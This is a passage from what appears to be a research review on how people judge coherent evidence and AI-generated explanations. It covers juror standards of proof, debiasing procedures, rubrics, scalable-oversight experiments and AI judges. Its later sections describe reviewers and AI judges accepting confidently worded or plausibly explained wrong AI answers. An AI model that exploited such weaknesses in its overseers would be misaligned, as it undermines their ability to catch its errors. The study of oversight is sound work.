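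Only changing how people weigh evidence corrects the overweighting of coherence, but a higher threshold can sometimes make up for it. The officer in the earlier example who overweights coherence is still 66% sure of the model after the contrary costing, when 32% would be justified. This officer follows the model if the threshold is 50% but overrules it, as a careful officer would, if the threshold is 80%. Without the costing, the 80% threshold would not make up for the overweighting, because this officer would be 92% sure and would follow the model, while a careful officer would be 73% sure and would not.

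### Telling jurors how sure to be

American juries must apply different standards of proof in different cases. In most civil cases the plaintiff wins on a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. In criminal cases the jury may convict only if it finds the defendant guilty "beyond a reasonable doubt". Decision theory ties the right threshold to the cost of each kind of mistake:

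threshold = cost of a false conviction / (cost of a false conviction + cost of a false acquittal)

If a wrong conviction and a wrong acquittal are equally bad, the threshold for conviction is 50%. Scurich (2012), in *The dynamics of reasonable doubt*, applies the same reasoning to the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that ten wrong acquittals are no worse than one wrong conviction, and gets a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%.

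Coherence shifts could make a strict standard of proof ineffective, because a juror who has to be very sure before convicting might keep re-rating the evidence until it feels conclusive. Glöckner and Engel (2013), in *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?*, tested this by giving mock jurors the US model instructions for either a stricter or a more lenient standard. The jurors convicted less often under the stricter instruction, and coherence shifts did not cancel the difference.

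Earlier results were mixed. In a 1985 study by Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton, verdicts followed the standard when the experimenters stated it as a number, but not when they used the customary legal wording. Glöckner and Engel's jurors did respond to legal wording, even though they had a poor idea of what it meant in numbers. In Engel and Glöckner's 2008 working paper of the same name, participants gave the minimum probability of guilt they would need to convict, and their answers for the two standards were too close together.

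The instruction changed the jurors' threshold for convicting, but testing whether it also helped them tell the guilty from the innocent would require a set of cases with both kinds of defendant.

### Numbers that jurors ignore

Glöckner and Engel also changed the probabilities stated in the evidence while keeping the overall facts of the case the same. Even very large changes did not affect the conviction rate or the jurors' estimates of how likely a conviction was.

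The case concerns an employee accused of stealing money from a company safe. A witness identifies him with a stated degree of certainty, few people knew the access code, and someone saw a car like his, which is uncommon in the region, at the scene. In his favor, someone saw him soon afterwards in a place that would have been hard to reach in that time. Glöckner and Engel suspected that jurors would recognize that eyewitnesses are unreliable but would not distinguish a witness who is 80% sure from one who is 99% sure.

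If we take the witness's certainty at face value, the difference between 80% and 99% is large. Suppose the rest of the evidence makes guilt 20% likely. Testimony from a witness who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of guilt by 80/20, or 4, which raises the probability to 50%. If the witness is right 99% of the time, the multiplier is 99 and the probability rises to 96%. A 50% probability is too low for a criminal conviction, while 96% is above Blackstone's threshold.

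Some of this insensitivity is sensible, because jurors have good reason not to take a witness's certainty at face value. They have less reason to discount objective figures, such as how common a type of car is. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) reused a version of the case in which the stated figures implied a probability of guilt above 99.9%. In the larger of its two experiments, each group's average estimate was only about 53% to 69%. Such low estimates also help to explain why the 2008 experiments produced fewer convictions under both standards than the researchers expected.

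People do respond to the quality of evidence in simpler settings. In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, Baumann and Friehe (2015) had participants play a game in which one player could take something from another and a third decided whether to punish. The third player's decision depended on how good the evidence was, but not on the size of the harm or the penalty. A figure may be easier to use when it is the main evidence a person has than when it is one detail in a story. Glöckner and Engel propose giving jurors something to compare figures with, to make the figures easier to evaluate.

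### Do people apply the threshold they profess?

Swiss law requires a judge in a civil case to be fully convinced, and legal writers who put a number on this usually say 90% or more. Schweizer (2013), in *The civil standard of proof*, asked Swiss judges and judicial clerks about a man who claimed to have lent a friend 20,000 francs without a written contract. When asked directly for their threshold, they gave a high one, in line with the law. But when Schweizer compared their decisions with how convinced they said they were, participants who were only 63% convinced were as likely to grant the claim as to reject it.

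Members of the German public had about the same effective threshold. So did Israeli trial lawyers in an earlier study by Zamir and Ritov, at about 70%. Israeli civil law requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, so the group with the stricter official standard had, if anything, the lower threshold in practice. This comparison shows that how someone describes a standard is poor evidence of the threshold they use. It cannot show that the official standard had no effect, because the studies differ in more than the law and nobody assigned the standards at random.

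Scurich argues that the threshold also drifts during a case. He had 156 people read a summary of a rape trial and stop after each of eight pieces of evidence. Each time, they rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and said whether they would convict. He then fitted a curve to the answers at each stage:

ln [P(convict) / (1 − P(convict))] = α + β × rating

The threshold, −α/β, is the rating at which half of participants would convict. It fell while the evidence pointed to guilt and rose again when the defence presented its case. Scurich suggests that people move the threshold away from the evidence to avoid a close decision. Two further experiments, with DNA evidence and character evidence, found the same pattern.

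There is a duller explanation. Suppose a rating is a noisy report of how convinced someone is. An unusually high rating then tends to overstate the person's conviction, and the overstatement is larger the further the rating lies above the group's average. Early in the trial, when the average was low, people who gave a rating of 80 were probably less convinced than they said, so few of them would convict and the threshold would look high. As the average rose, the threshold would seem to fall, even if nobody's true threshold had changed:

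estimated threshold = average rating + (true threshold − average rating) / reliability

Here *reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences in conviction. A fixed threshold of 68.5 and a reliability of 0.59 produce results close to Scurich's.

| Stage of the trial | Average rating of guilt | Would convict | Scurich's estimated threshold | Threshold predicted by noise alone |
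|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first piece of evidence | 38.5 | 12% | 89.5 | 89.3 |
| After all the incriminating evidence | 64.6 | 31% | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| After the defence's evidence | 52.8 | 20% | 78.8 | 79.4 |

These two values were chosen to fit Scurich's eight estimates, and they match all of them to within 3.5 points. This doesn't prove that the threshold stayed constant, but we can't distinguish a drifting threshold from noisy ratings in this experiment. Scurich also didn't compare different standards, so we don't know whether a precise one would have kept the threshold steadier.

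An experiment by Phillips (2002), which Scurich describes, gives better evidence that people bend a standard. Participants played accountants who had to report a company if there was "significant doubt" that it would survive the year. Those who had decided to report the company defined "significant" as a lower level of doubt than those who had decided not to. In a follow-up, the two groups' definitions differed only after the final decision, not halfway through the task. So participants seem to have adjusted their definitions to justify decisions they had already made. Scurich objects that the definition people give may not be the threshold they applied. Even so, a shifting definition is a problem for a supervisor who asks afterwards whether the reviewer met the standard.

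### Fixing the criteria before seeing the candidates

Recruiters can also change which qualities they care about to suit the candidate they prefer. In one experiment in Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005), people judged a man or a woman applying to be a police chief. The applicant was either streetwise or well educated. Participants gave more importance to whichever credentials the man had, though they did not claim that his were better than the woman's. In another experiment, the discrimination disappeared among participants who committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender.

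This resembles the coherence shift, because in both cases people adjust their premises to fit a conclusion. But the conclusion here came from a preference for one gender over the other, not from a persuasive account. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants agreed about the facts of each application, and the commitment fixed how much those facts should count. It would not help someone who had the facts wrong. If the programme officer committed in advance to rejecting any proposal with an unrealistic budget, the rationale about the lone interviewer would still mislead the officer about whether this budget is realistic. The commitment would help more if the rationale shifted attention to other criteria, for example by playing down a sound budget and emphasising the proposal's lack of novelty.

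One experiment is weak evidence for a general rule, and repeating it with the same jobs might no longer work, because an experiment cannot show that a commitment removes a bias if the bias is absent. In a 2023 meta-analysis of field experiments on hiring, Michael Schaerer and colleagues found that discrimination against women applying for typically male jobs had declined and was no longer detectable in the latest decade of data. Discrimination against men applying for typically female jobs had persisted, so those jobs would make a better test.

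Research on judges suggests that the form of the criteria matters. In *Judicial Decision-Making*, Engel (2022) surveys the experiments and reports that legal training reduced the effect of stereotypes only when the rules people had learned were simple and did not call for judgement. Telling people to disregard something is less effective. Judges found it hard to ignore evidence they knew was inadmissible, and in experiments with complete mock cases, real judges were strongly influenced by clearly irrelevant personal characteristics of the defendant.

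In Lane and colleagues' study, people screening health innovations had a fixed list of criteria, but GPT-4's written reasons still swayed them on the subjective criteria. Since every screener had the list, we don't know whether the reasons would have swayed them more without it.

### Changing the order of the evidence

Trial rules also affect the order in which people hear the evidence, which may affect how they weigh it. Under German law the defendant has the last word, while in American federal trials the prosecution may rebut the defence's closing argument. Engel, Glöckner and Timme asked whether this order matters. A juror who forms a coherent story early might force later evidence to fit it, which would favour the side that speaks first. But the latest evidence gets the most attention, so speaking last would be an advantage. Older experiments had found both effects.

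They ran two experiments using the case of the stolen money, with 221 and 332 participants, and told everyone to convict only if the evidence left no reasonable doubt. Some participants saw the incriminating evidence first and others saw a balanced mixture. In the second experiment, another group saw the exonerating evidence first. Roughly half of the participants in each experiment also had to say halfway through which verdict they were leaning towards. The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical model for the participants in the second experiment who had to do this.

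| Evidence in the first half | Leaned towards conviction halfway | Average final estimate of guilt | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating only | 60.5% | 53.3% | 32.6% |
| Mixed | 26.7% | 59.5% | 45.0% |
| Exonerating only | 11.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% |

Later evidence counted for more. The group that leaned most towards conviction at the halfway point convicted least often in the end. Asking people which way they leaned had no overall effect on their verdicts or estimates of guilt, so stating a provisional view did not make them stick to it. In the first experiment, the order of the evidence clearly changed estimates of guilt, but its direct effect on verdicts could have been due to chance.

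Engel and colleagues conclude that people correct for the bias in their provisional view, but the participants seem to have replaced one bias with another. All the groups had seen essentially the same evidence by the end, so they should have reached the same verdict. A strict standard of proof did not prevent the new bias, although we can't tell whether it helped because no group was given a looser standard.

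The order did not change the size of the coherence shifts either. In every group, people's ratings of the evidence moved towards their verdict by about half a point on an 11-point scale. So an organisation can influence which conclusion people reach by changing the order of the evidence, but people still re-rate the evidence to fit that conclusion.

### Asking people to consider the opposite

Asking people to consider the alternative is a more direct way to change how they weigh evidence. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). In one experiment, people with strong views on the death penalty read research for and against its deterrent effect. The researchers told some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite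 result. Asking about the opposite result reduced bias more than asking for fairness did. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had a similar outcome.

An officer who asks "would the model's rationale read just as well if its recommendation were wrong?" is estimating the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is needed to judge how strongly the rationale supports the recommendation. A general appeal to be careful doesn't tell the officer to estimate this or any other quantity.

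The theory of coherence-based reasoning also gives reason to expect a benefit, because it holds that people become overconfident when the rival conclusion comes to seem weaker. Dan Simon has recommended a similar instruction for jurors. Brenner and colleagues' study of legal disputes provides some indirect support, since students made less one-sided predictions when they were only asked how strong the missing arguments were likely to be.

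People who consider alternatives unprompted also tend to be less certain. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* contrasts jurors who select evidence to build a single story with jurors who build several and test them against the evidence. The single-story jurors chose more extreme verdicts and were very sure of them. But jurors who habitually look for alternatives may differ in other ways, so the result does not show that instructing jurors to do so would have the same effect. Engel's survey describes an experiment on procedure, in which experimenters biased people in the role of judge against one party. The bias was smaller when each party presented its own case than when a single investigator led the inquiry.

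### Scoring evidence against several hypotheses

Intelligence agencies turned the same idea into a written procedure. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well does not help the analyst choose between them. The analyst tentatively favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

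In theory, this is an excellent defence against giving coherence too much weight. The programme officer would write "the model is right" and "the model misread the proposal" at the top of the table and enter "the rationale hangs together" as a piece of evidence. The officer would then drop that evidence because it is consistent with both hypotheses, but keep the costing because it fits the second one better.

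In practice, ACH has had disappointing results. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people with no professional experience of intelligence analysis. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) gave a probability problem to analysts who had recently been trained in ACH and used it, and to analysts who used no particular method. The ACH group better judged how useful each piece of information was, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel (2019) reported that trained analysts skipped some steps, and that the evidence on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed.

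One likely weakness of a table of consistent and inconsistent marks is that it does not record how strong the evidence is. The costing was six times as likely if the model was wrong as if it was right, but the officer could give the same mark to a finding that was only slightly more likely if the model was wrong. The table also does not show how to turn the marks into a probability. Mandel and colleagues got much better results by correcting the analysts' probabilities so that they added up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61%.

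### Scoring each criterion before the overall judgement

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed another procedure in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). A team making a large decision, such as whether to buy a company, first lists the assessments that matter. It scores each one from the facts, as independently of the others as possible, and discusses the overall decision only after scoring them all. The aim is to stop an early overall impression from influencing the individual scores.

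The best evidence for scoring criteria separately before making an overall judgement comes from job interviews. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers against set criteria, predict job performance better than unstructured conversations do. Kahneman designed one for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers scored six traits one at a time and only then gave an intuitive overall rating, which was as useful as the sum of the six scores. But structured interviews standardise the questions as well as the scoring, so their success doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from delaying the overall judgement. The interview evidence also doesn't test the full procedure on business decisions.

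Experiments on coherence shifts give reason to doubt that scoring first is enough. In a study by Simon, Snow and Read that Scurich describes, participants first read unconnected stories. In one, a programmer identified the man she had seen leaving flowers on a colleague's desk, and participants rated how much her identification proved. They later read a theft case in which a technician identified the suspect in much the same way. Their ratings of the technician's identification depended on their verdict, even though they had already rated a very similar one on its own. The shift also occurred when the experimenters assigned the verdict at random.

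These participants had no reason to treat their early ratings as binding, and Holyoak and Simon found that people misremember such ratings. A separate score is more likely to help if the reviewer writes it down, has to give a reason for changing it, and combines it with the other scores in a way agreed beforehand.

### What could carry over to AI explanations

The effect of a stated threshold is the most likely to carry over. An officer who must be 80% sure before following the model will probably reject more of its recommendations, including some that are right. An 80% threshold is worth setting if following a wrong recommendation is about four times as bad as overruling a right one. It is less clear that telling the officer the model's record would help, because Glöckner and Engel's jurors ignored bare figures like "right 70% of the time". The officer might make better use of a comparison,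 for instance that the previous model was right 90% of the time.

No threshold for accepting explanations can help a reviewer who cannot tell good ones from bad ones. In Levy and colleagues' study, readers did little better than chance at finding the sentence that had mattered in a model's reasoning text. If a foundation told such readers to be stricter about accepting an explanation as faithful, they would reject faithful and unfaithful explanations at nearly the same rate.

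Unlike most reviewers, a juror also hears an opposing lawyer, who has a strong incentive to find the staffing table and read it aloud. An officer who considers the opposite after reading only the model's rationale can imagine that the budget might pay for more interviewers but cannot know that it does. Considering the opposite is therefore more useful if it leads the officer to check the proposal. The experiments on order suggest reading the proposal after the rationale, so that the facts come last. The story model and the network model suggest reading the proposal first, and the physicians in Xu and colleagues' study were more deferential when they saw a written explanation at the start.

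Criteria may carry over least well to AI explanations. Job applicants cannot change their work history when a recruiter announces the criteria, but a language model given the foundation's criteria can write a fluent paragraph on each one, whether or not it has read the proposal correctly. The officer would then find the rationale complete as well as coherent, and would give it credit for that if the checklist covered only whether the model had addressed every criterion. The checklist could avoid this by requiring the officer to find the number of interviewers in the proposal.

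## Do rubrics and review procedures make people better judges of AI explanations?

No one appears to have published a randomised experiment on whether rubrics or review procedures make people better judges of AI explanations. An experimenter could give some of a foundation's programme officers, chosen at random, a scoring sheet for the grant model's rationales or a procedure to follow before accepting one, then compare how well officers with and without this help tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Tests with people are rare in this field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) checked whether researchers had tested their methods in an experiment with people, and found that fewer than 1% of papers reported one.

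The evidence is indirect. Most studies of rubrics give every rater the same criteria, as Lane and colleagues did with their screeners. These studies can show that raters still make mistakes, but not how many mistakes the criteria prevented. Experiments on review procedures assign people at random, but they change what reviewers see or do, not the standard they apply.

### Checking confident text for errors

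Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked paid raters to answer yes or no to whether chatbot outputs contained specific types of error. The outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, not explanations of an AI's decision. But the raters had the same difficulty as someone reviewing a rationale, because it is easier to notice how a text reads than to check its claims. For factual errors, the instructions told them to look things up on Wikipedia or Google.

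To vary the tone, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. They also checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error. The table leaves out cases where the model refused to answer.

| Style of output | Had factual errors, according to raters | Had factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
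| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters found the fewest factual errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked 300 outputs across five styles (the other two were simple and complex language), or about 60 per style, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance. They also acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased, but neither problem plausibly explains the gap between the raters' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6%.

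Confident wording evidently swayed these raters despite a precise criterion, but the criterion might have worked better if they had had more time. They earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time, they had to read a prompt and two outputs and make 14 judgements about errors, so few of them can have looked up many facts.

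Raters also had trouble keeping the criteria apart. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response that a model had written to a different prompt. An irrelevant response isn't necessarily factually wrong or self-contradictory, but raters marked these responses down on both counts, even though the instructions asked them to judge each criterion separately where possible. The researchers suspect that raters first formed an overall impression that influenced their other ratings. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony's procedure is supposed to prevent this by delaying the overall judgement, but a rater can still form one early when a form has separate boxes for each criterion. An officer impressed by a rationale's logic might tick "the evidence is accurate" because of that impression.

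One comparison in the study comes close to testing a rubric. Some raters checked each output against a list of error types before giving it an overall score, while others gave a score without seeing the list. The scores from raters who used the list were more closely related to almost every type of error, which Hosking and colleagues take as a sign that the list influenced the scores. However, they compared the first group's scores with the same people's error marks, and the second group's scores with marks made by other people, so the first relationship would probably be stronger even if the list had no effect. The two groups' average scores for each source of text differed by at most 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and the study did not measure whether the list made anyone's overall score more accurate.

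### What people prefer when they have no criteria

People without a rubric can sometimes avoid being swayed by style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human preferences with those of reward models, which learn to predict which responses people prefer. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or jargon. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote determined the preferred answer. The researchers gave participants no criteria, but required them to justify each choice and warned that careless submissions would be rejected.

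People chose the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs and the one with more jargon in 20.9%. They were about evenly split on answers that flattered the user. They chose answers with lists roughly nine times out of ten, about as often as the reward models did. The researchers judged the pairs that differed in vagueness themselves, because the questions required specialist knowledge, so those results are weak evidence about ordinary reviewers.

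A reader can find an answer long-winded and still believe it, so the dislike of length need not conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations make people more confident. Padding is also more obvious next to a shorter version of the same answer, and the programme officer sees only one rationale. Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 pairs of answers from an existing training dataset, where the two answers could differ in many ways. When only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature stands out more when little else differs.

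Having to justify their choices may have made participants more careful, but the study had no comparison group that didn't have to. The study also did not vary coherence or test whether people could detect false claims. Its results count against the idea that raters always fall for impressive language, but they don't show that raters would reject a false explanation written in plain language.

### A rubric that leaves out truth

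*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric designed specifically for explanations, which it sorts into three types. A *commentary* states a choice and gives a reason for it, a *justification* adds evidence, and an *argument* adds emotional language or words such as "undeniably" that signal the writer's attitude.

The evaluator then judges up to eight qualities in turn, each with a yes or no. Every explanation must be grammatical, well worded, cohesive (with suitable linking words), concise, appropriate and coherent. The evidence in a justification must also be plausible, and an argument must make the writer's stance clear. If an explanation fails any of the first six checks, the evaluator labels it a bad commentary and stops.

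Truth is not one of the eight qualities. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues adapt their definition of plausibility from Agarwal and colleagues, and it depends on what makes sense to people. They say they did not intend the rubric to evaluate whether explanations are true, because they wanted something anyone could use on any task, and checking truth requires different sources and expertise for each task. They also excluded fidelity (another word for faithfulness) because they considered it too specific to AI models.

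An officer who had not seen the staffing table would probably rate the rationale about the lone interviewer a good justification, because it states a recommendation, gives a reason, supports the reason with a calculation and is concise. Another rationale that correctly reports three interviewers but repeats a sentence from the proposal would fail the check for conciseness. It would therefore count as a bad commentary, and the officer would not go on to assess its evidence.

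Something similar probably happened in the researchers' own data. They collected explanations from people and language models on four tasks and kept them whether or not the answers were right. On the essay-grading task, the models chose the correct grade only 47.6% of the time. Yet the evaluators rated few explanations as bad on any task, so some explanations for wrong grades must have passed. When the evaluators did fault a model's explanation, it was usually for not being concise.

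The two human evaluators agreed closely, scoring 0.86 and 0.88 on an agreement measure the researchers designed for the rubric. This shows that people can apply the rubric consistently, but not that it makes them more accurate, since two evaluators who skip the same check will also agree.

A rubric can sensibly leave out truth if a separate score covers it. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), which covers life-cycle assessment (the study of a product's environmental impact), reviewers rated the scientific accuracy of each response, then rated how well explained it was regardless of whether its citations were correct. A foundation could do the same, but it should not add the two scores, because good writing could then make up for a false rationale. The officer would also have to keep the two judgements separate, which Hosking and colleagues' raters found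 difficult.

### When deferring looks like oversight

Researchers in *scalable oversight* study how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are, including by following procedures for reviewing AI answers. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a chatbot answered difficult questions better than people alone or the chatbot alone. This seemed to show that people can find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

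Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggest a less impressive explanation, that many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. On questions of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they sent none.

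This strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone evaluating an argument. If a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions, and the model is right about a share *m* of the others, then

accuracy together = k + (1 − k) × m

Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Working alone, they would get 47.5% right. Now suppose they can consult a model that is right 60% of the time, both on the questions they know and on those they don't. If they use the model's answers only where they don't know their own, they would get 72% right. If the model improves until it knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing and cannot catch the model's remaining errors.

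The number of messages only roughly indicates what participants were doing. They may have asked more when a question was hard, so the pattern does not show that talking to the chatbot misled them. The pattern also did not appear in a second task, where participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. This fits the explanation that participants answered from prior knowledge in the first task, because they could not have known the answers beforehand in the second. For the same reason, prior knowledge cannot account for any benefit on the second task.

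### Showing the case for both answers

Asking a reviewer to consider the opposite is less useful if the reviewer cannot think of any arguments for it, but a model can supply them. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* tested this with 80 people, who each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be deceptive. Each group saw the claims either alone or with Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, or both the passages and the explanation.

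The table divides the claims by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right, even for the groups that did not see that verdict. The discrimination values (d') are calculated from the group averages.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d' | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | 2.53 |
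| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | 1.01 |

Reading the passages took an extra minute and a half per claim. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. Out of 100 such claims, people who read passages would make about 4 fewer mistakes than people who read explanations on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, and about 6 more on the claims it got right. Even ignoring the extra time, the passages would be better only if accepting a wrong verdict were at least one and a half times as bad as rejecting a right one. This is a rough estimate, because each group had only 16 people.

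Arguments for both sides significantly reduced overreliance, but people who read them were not significantly more accurate than people who read the passages. Adding an explanation to the passages gave no benefit over the passages alone.

One of the claims shows how a second argument can help. It correctly stated that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's case against the claim cited proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had already been there. It also argued that having 14 known moons contradicts having more than 13. Such a poor argument gives readers good reason to prefer the other side.

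On other claims, the model's explanations for both answers may be equally convincing. That should make readers less willing to rely on either one, but it doesn't help them tell which answer is right. This could be why overreliance fell without a clear gain in accuracy.

People who saw both sides may also have relied on ChatGPT less because they did not see its verdict, whereas people who saw one explanation did. The programme officer always sees the grant model's recommendation, so a better test would show people the verdict along with the two arguments.

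Recchia and colleagues tried a similar procedure with 192 people, who each answered four difficult questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half also read a "one-turn debate", in which a model argued for each of the two possible answers. These participants got 73% of the questions right, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. The people without debates did significantly worse than the model (p = 0.003), while those with debates did not (p = 0.37). But each group gave only about 384 answers, so the 4-point difference between the groups could easily be chance. Both groups would have scored at least as well on average by accepting whatever the model said.

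### Twenty minutes of research per question

The main experiment in the same paper gave reviewers better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers and asked each 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the researchers made sure nobody could find the answer by searching for the question's exact wording. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

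For each question, participants followed the same steps:

1. They estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.
2. They read GPT-4's answer, with its reasons, and revised the estimate.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI.
4. They gave a final estimate.

In the second step, half of the participants also received about six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check that particular answer. Because the list resembles a checklist and the researchers assigned it at random, this is perhaps the closest anyone has come to the missing experiment on rubrics. However, the list contained things to look up, not criteria an answer had to meet.

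The list did not help. Participants who had it got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74% (p = 0.19). People in both groups spent 16 hours each on research (twenty minutes on each of 48 questions), but they would have scored 75% by accepting every one of GPT-4's answers.

The list may even have done slight harm. In another preregistered analysis, participants with the list gained less confidence in the correct answers than the others did (p = 0.010). An exploratory analysis suggests that this difference came from the cases where GPT-4 was right. Participants with the list moved less towards its correct answers than the others did, while both groups moved equally towards its wrong ones. But the disadvantage appeared only among the first 67 participants, not the 39 who followed, so it may not be reliable.

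Participants' confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose when they first read them, then rose again after the research. One participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". That can be a fair reason for a single reviewer to become more confident. Suppose a reviewer is 75% sure of an answer, and that research would turn up a contradiction 40% of the time if the answer were wrong and never if it were right. A reviewer who finds no contradiction should then be

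0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.60) = 83% sure

But the other 40% of searches on wrong answers would reveal the mistake and reduce confidence to zero. A rational reviewer's average confidence in the wrong answers would therefore fall from 75% to 50%. More generally, informative research should on average lower a well-informed, rational reviewer's confidence in false answers. The freelancers' confidence went up, so many of them probably gave too much weight to something. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. There were only 12 wrong answers, though, and what participants found online about those questions may have been unusually misleading.

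The research helped somewhat, because participants moved further towards GPT-4's right answers than towards its wrong ones, but it didn't reveal enough mistakes. Subject experts reviewed the suggested questions for the 12 wrong answers and judged that, on average, only 39% were likely to steer a non-expert towards the correct answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% were. GPT-4 had written both the wrong answers and the advice for checking them. If the grant model had misread the staffing table, it might similarly tell the officer to look up typical interviewing speeds in rural districts, which would not reveal the mistake.

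Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. This fits what participants wrote, but every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, and a group that hadn't seen it might have made some of the same mistakes. The researchers also did not vary the coherence of GPT-4's answers, so the experiment can't show whether coherent reasoning made the answers harder to reject.

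### Answering before seeing the AI

A reviewer who answers first has something to compare the AI's answer with. All of the freelancers did this and still did no better than the model, so answering first is not enough when reviewers know little about the subject. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiments, physicians who received written explanations deferred to the AI less if they decided first, but they were no more accurate.

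Less deference is not always an improvement, because a reviewer who has already chosen an answer may be reluctant to give it up. When people in Berger and colleagues' data disagreed with the AI, they accepted only 34% of its right answers, though they also resisted 80% of its wrong ones. On a question with two possible answers, a person with these habits gets the following share of disagreements right, where *q* is how often the AI is right when the two disagree:

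0.34 × q + 0.80 × (1 − q)

If the AI is right in 75% of disagreements, the person gets about 46% of them right, compared with 75% for someone who always accepts the AI's answer. The person does better than someone who always accepts it only if the AI is right in fewer than about 55% of disagreements. These figures don't show that answering first caused the reluctance to switch, because testing that requires a comparison with people who saw the AI's answer from the start.

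Answering first is therefore more likely to help a reviewer who knows the subject or can examine the evidence. A programme officer who estimates the staffing needs from the proposal before opening the rationale will have read the staffing table, and will notice that the model's figure is different. Writing down only a first impression would leave the officer with little to compare with the model's calculation. Reading the proposal properly takes much of the time that the grant model was supposed to save, so the foundation could ask for it only for large grants or a random sample.

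### Handing the review to another model

A second AI model could apply a rubric to every rationale in seconds, but it may be lenient. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues gave their rubric to six language models, which tended to classify explanations as justifications. Human evaluators gave most of the verdicts that an explanation lacked a clear choice or a reason. The researchers also used GPT-4o as a third evaluator, but let it judge only the individual criteria, not the overall quality, because earlier research had found that models favour their own text. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges preferred flattering answers in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people were evenly split.

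AI judges also accept more wrong answers when the answers come with a plausible explanation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The models always saw the picture and were told to assess the answer against it, so they had a clear criterion.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
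|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations lowered the models' threshold for accepting an answer by about 0.4, but on average did not clearly change how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues' participants and the lay people in Xu and colleagues' melanoma experiment showed the same pattern. The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points because they accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

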